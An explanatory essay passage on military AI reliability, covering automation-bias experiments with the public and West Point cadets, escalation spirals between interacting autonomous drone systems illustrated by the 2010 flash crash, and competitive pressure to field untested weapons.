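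Better software may also make its users less careful. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

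After most answers, the participant received advice and could change the answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so its accuracy was unrelated to how they described the adviser.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, rising to a peak of 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and falling to 16 per cent among those with the most. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, then become more selective as they learn more.

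Describing the AI as extensively tested increased the rate at which people followed its advice by about 1.7 percentage points. The effect is small but matters most here, because a reputation for reliability made people more likely to follow advice that was no better.

A changed answer is not always a sign of automation bias, since the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to want help, because in the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who know they are guessing may reasonably defer to almost any source of advice.

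Military training seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

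However, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected members of the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life, and Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. It also means that trained officers may lose the most vigilance when they hear that a system has passed its tests.

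The comparison has some weaknesses. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken the test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. The test also covered only errors in which a person acts on bad advice, not failures to notice something the software did not flag, the kind of failure officials described at US Central Command after the Minab school strike.

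Neither experiment followed people who had worked with a dependable system for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that comes closer to that situation. It found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experimental figures give a rough idea of how much harm complacency could do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year and its users accept 18.2 per cent of them, as the public did, so that 182 get through. If engineers reduce the errors to 100, no more than 100 can get through, even if the users stop checking. Users as careful as the cadets would let through 83 of the original 1,000 errors, so if they stopped checking the improved system, the number would rise to 100. Complacency can therefore cancel a tenfold improvement, but only if users check well at first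 and then stop almost completely. If the cadets came to accept half of the remaining 100 errors, 50 would get through, which is still fewer than the original 83.

Trusting software too little can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. On this account, a crew that trusted the system more would not have shot down the airliner.

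In the newer experiment, both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

The evidence on trust thus shows that reliability has a real but limited benefit. It is also a reason to confirm a system's output independently. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the designs that best reduce automation bias prompt users to verify the output themselves. Commanders could also put known errors into exercises and record how many their staff catch.

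### Two systems that each work as designed

Two autonomous systems can produce a dangerous result together even when neither makes an error. CNAS gives the example of forces that meet in a disputed area. Soldiers can understand a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when the result is not what its commander would have wanted.

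Suppose Arland and Belmark both use software to manage their drone patrols along the river. Each program sends three drones for every two it detects on the other side, because its designers wanted to keep an advantage. Arland sends eight drones on a routine patrol. Belmark's program responds with 12, Arland's with 18 and Belmark's with 27. After six responses, Arland has about 90 drones at the border. If each response takes a minute, the build-up takes six minutes, and each government sees the other massing forces.

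The number of drones grows when the product of the two response ratios is above 1. Here the product is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If Belmark's program sent only one drone for every two it detected, the product would be 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the number would shrink. Belmark could therefore stop the spiral without any change to Arland's software.

Testing either program by itself would reveal no fault. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and that errors acceptable in a system alone can compound. Arland's testers could run their program against a range of imagined opponents, but they would have to guess how Belmark's program responds.

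The best-documented spiral of this kind occurred in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to an official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in milliseconds, soon began to buy the contracts and resell them to one another.

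These resales added to the trading volume, which determined how much the selling program sold. If trading rose from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, the program would increase its sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even if no new investor wanted to buy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Leading share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and the fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

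An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. According to the regulators, the selling program had done what its users told it to do. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that not everyone in the business accepted the regulators' account, so even in this example it is somewhat uncertain how much the interaction between programs contributed.

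War differs from trading in several ways, some of them reassuring. A trading program can buy and resell a contract within a fraction of a second, but a drone needs minutes to reach a border, and a missile battery can run out of missiles. Armed forces also usually require an officer's permission to fire, whereas the traders let their software make each purchase. No public record shows two military systems driving each other into a battle.

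Other differences make war more dangerous. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. After the 2010 flash crash, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), regulators added rules that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that no regulator can impose such a halt on states, which would have to agree on one themselves. The market also regained its losses quickly, while a war between automated forces could do catastrophic and lasting harm, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes.

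This objection shows that reliability is not enough, because more reliable patrol software would send the extra drones more dependably. Reliability still helps, because a false detection could start the same spiral, and better recognition would prevent that.

The remedy is a slower response. Arland's program could propose reinforcements and wait half an hour for an officer to approve them. The six-minute build-up would then take at least an hour and a half, even if Belmark's program still responded immediately. Arland could introduce the delay alone, or both sides could commit to it in an incidents agreement. The delay must be long enough for people to understand the situation. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

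Delay suits patrols and alert levels better than missile defence, where waiting half an hour would mean not defending at all. Delay can also put a country at a disadvantage once fighting begins. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems would let a country fight faster than opponents without them, and that the fear of losing quickly could encourage rapid escalation to nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that autonomous systems could help countries buy time, partly by making communications and command more resilient.

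### Pressure to field weapons early

The last objection is that competing governments may not wait for AI to become reliable. Scharre does not think states are in an AI arms race, a term that usually implies military spending growing by more than 10 per cent a year. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre argues that believing in a race can still do harm. If Arland expects Belmark to field a new weapon soon, it may shorten its own tests, which gives Belmark more reason to do the same.

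His main example of a shortcut is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition and carried out 33. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline, a different pressure from competition with a rival army. The example shows that armed forces skip tests under pressure, but the claim that a rival would create similar pressure is an inference.

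CNAS adds that the pressure has historically been highest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will be most tempted to field untested systems in a crisis.

The usual reply is that commanders have their own reasons to reject unreliable weapons. A weapon that fails can lose them a battle, and one that fires at the wrong time can kill their own soldiers. Scharre accepts that armed forces want systems they can trust and control, and that military equipment often must withstand harsher conditions than commercial products. He also acknowledges that the American military usually adopts technology slowly.

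He doubts that this is enough. Slow institutions can still rush a single step. The F-35 fighter programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the aircraft went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces also tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces.

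The reply is most convincing for failures that commanders see often. If a drone misses three targets in ten, its users will complain within a week. Suppose it hits 95 targets in 100 but strikes a neighbouring state's border post once in 10,000 attacks. A commander who orders 2,000 attacks has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing such a strike and will probably recommend the drone to others. Commanders' desire for dependable weapons therefore gives little protection against the rare failures that could start a conflict. Even visible faults can persist, as Patriot's identification problem did.

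Competition casts doubt on whether governments will make military AI reliable before they use it, though it does not disprove the claim that reliable AI would make escalation less likely. The most direct response is independent testing by officials with the authority to delay a weapon. Scharre also recommends that governments stop talking about an arms race and invest visibly in test facilities. Visible investment is a more credible signal than a declaration because it costs money.

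A government may object that its rival will not do the same. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds that the United States, Britain and India have published similar principles for military AI, while China has affirmed only more general aims such as safety and control. An American commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would test their systems less rigorously than the United States would.

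Arland would still gain from testing its weapons if Belmark did not. Suppose each side's untested weapons have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is then 19 per cent. If testing reduces the chance for Arland's weapons to 1 per cent and Belmark changes nothing, the combined chance falls to about 11 per cent. But Arland would field its weapons later, and if Belmark attacked in the meantime, the delay could harm Arland more than the avoided incidents would have.
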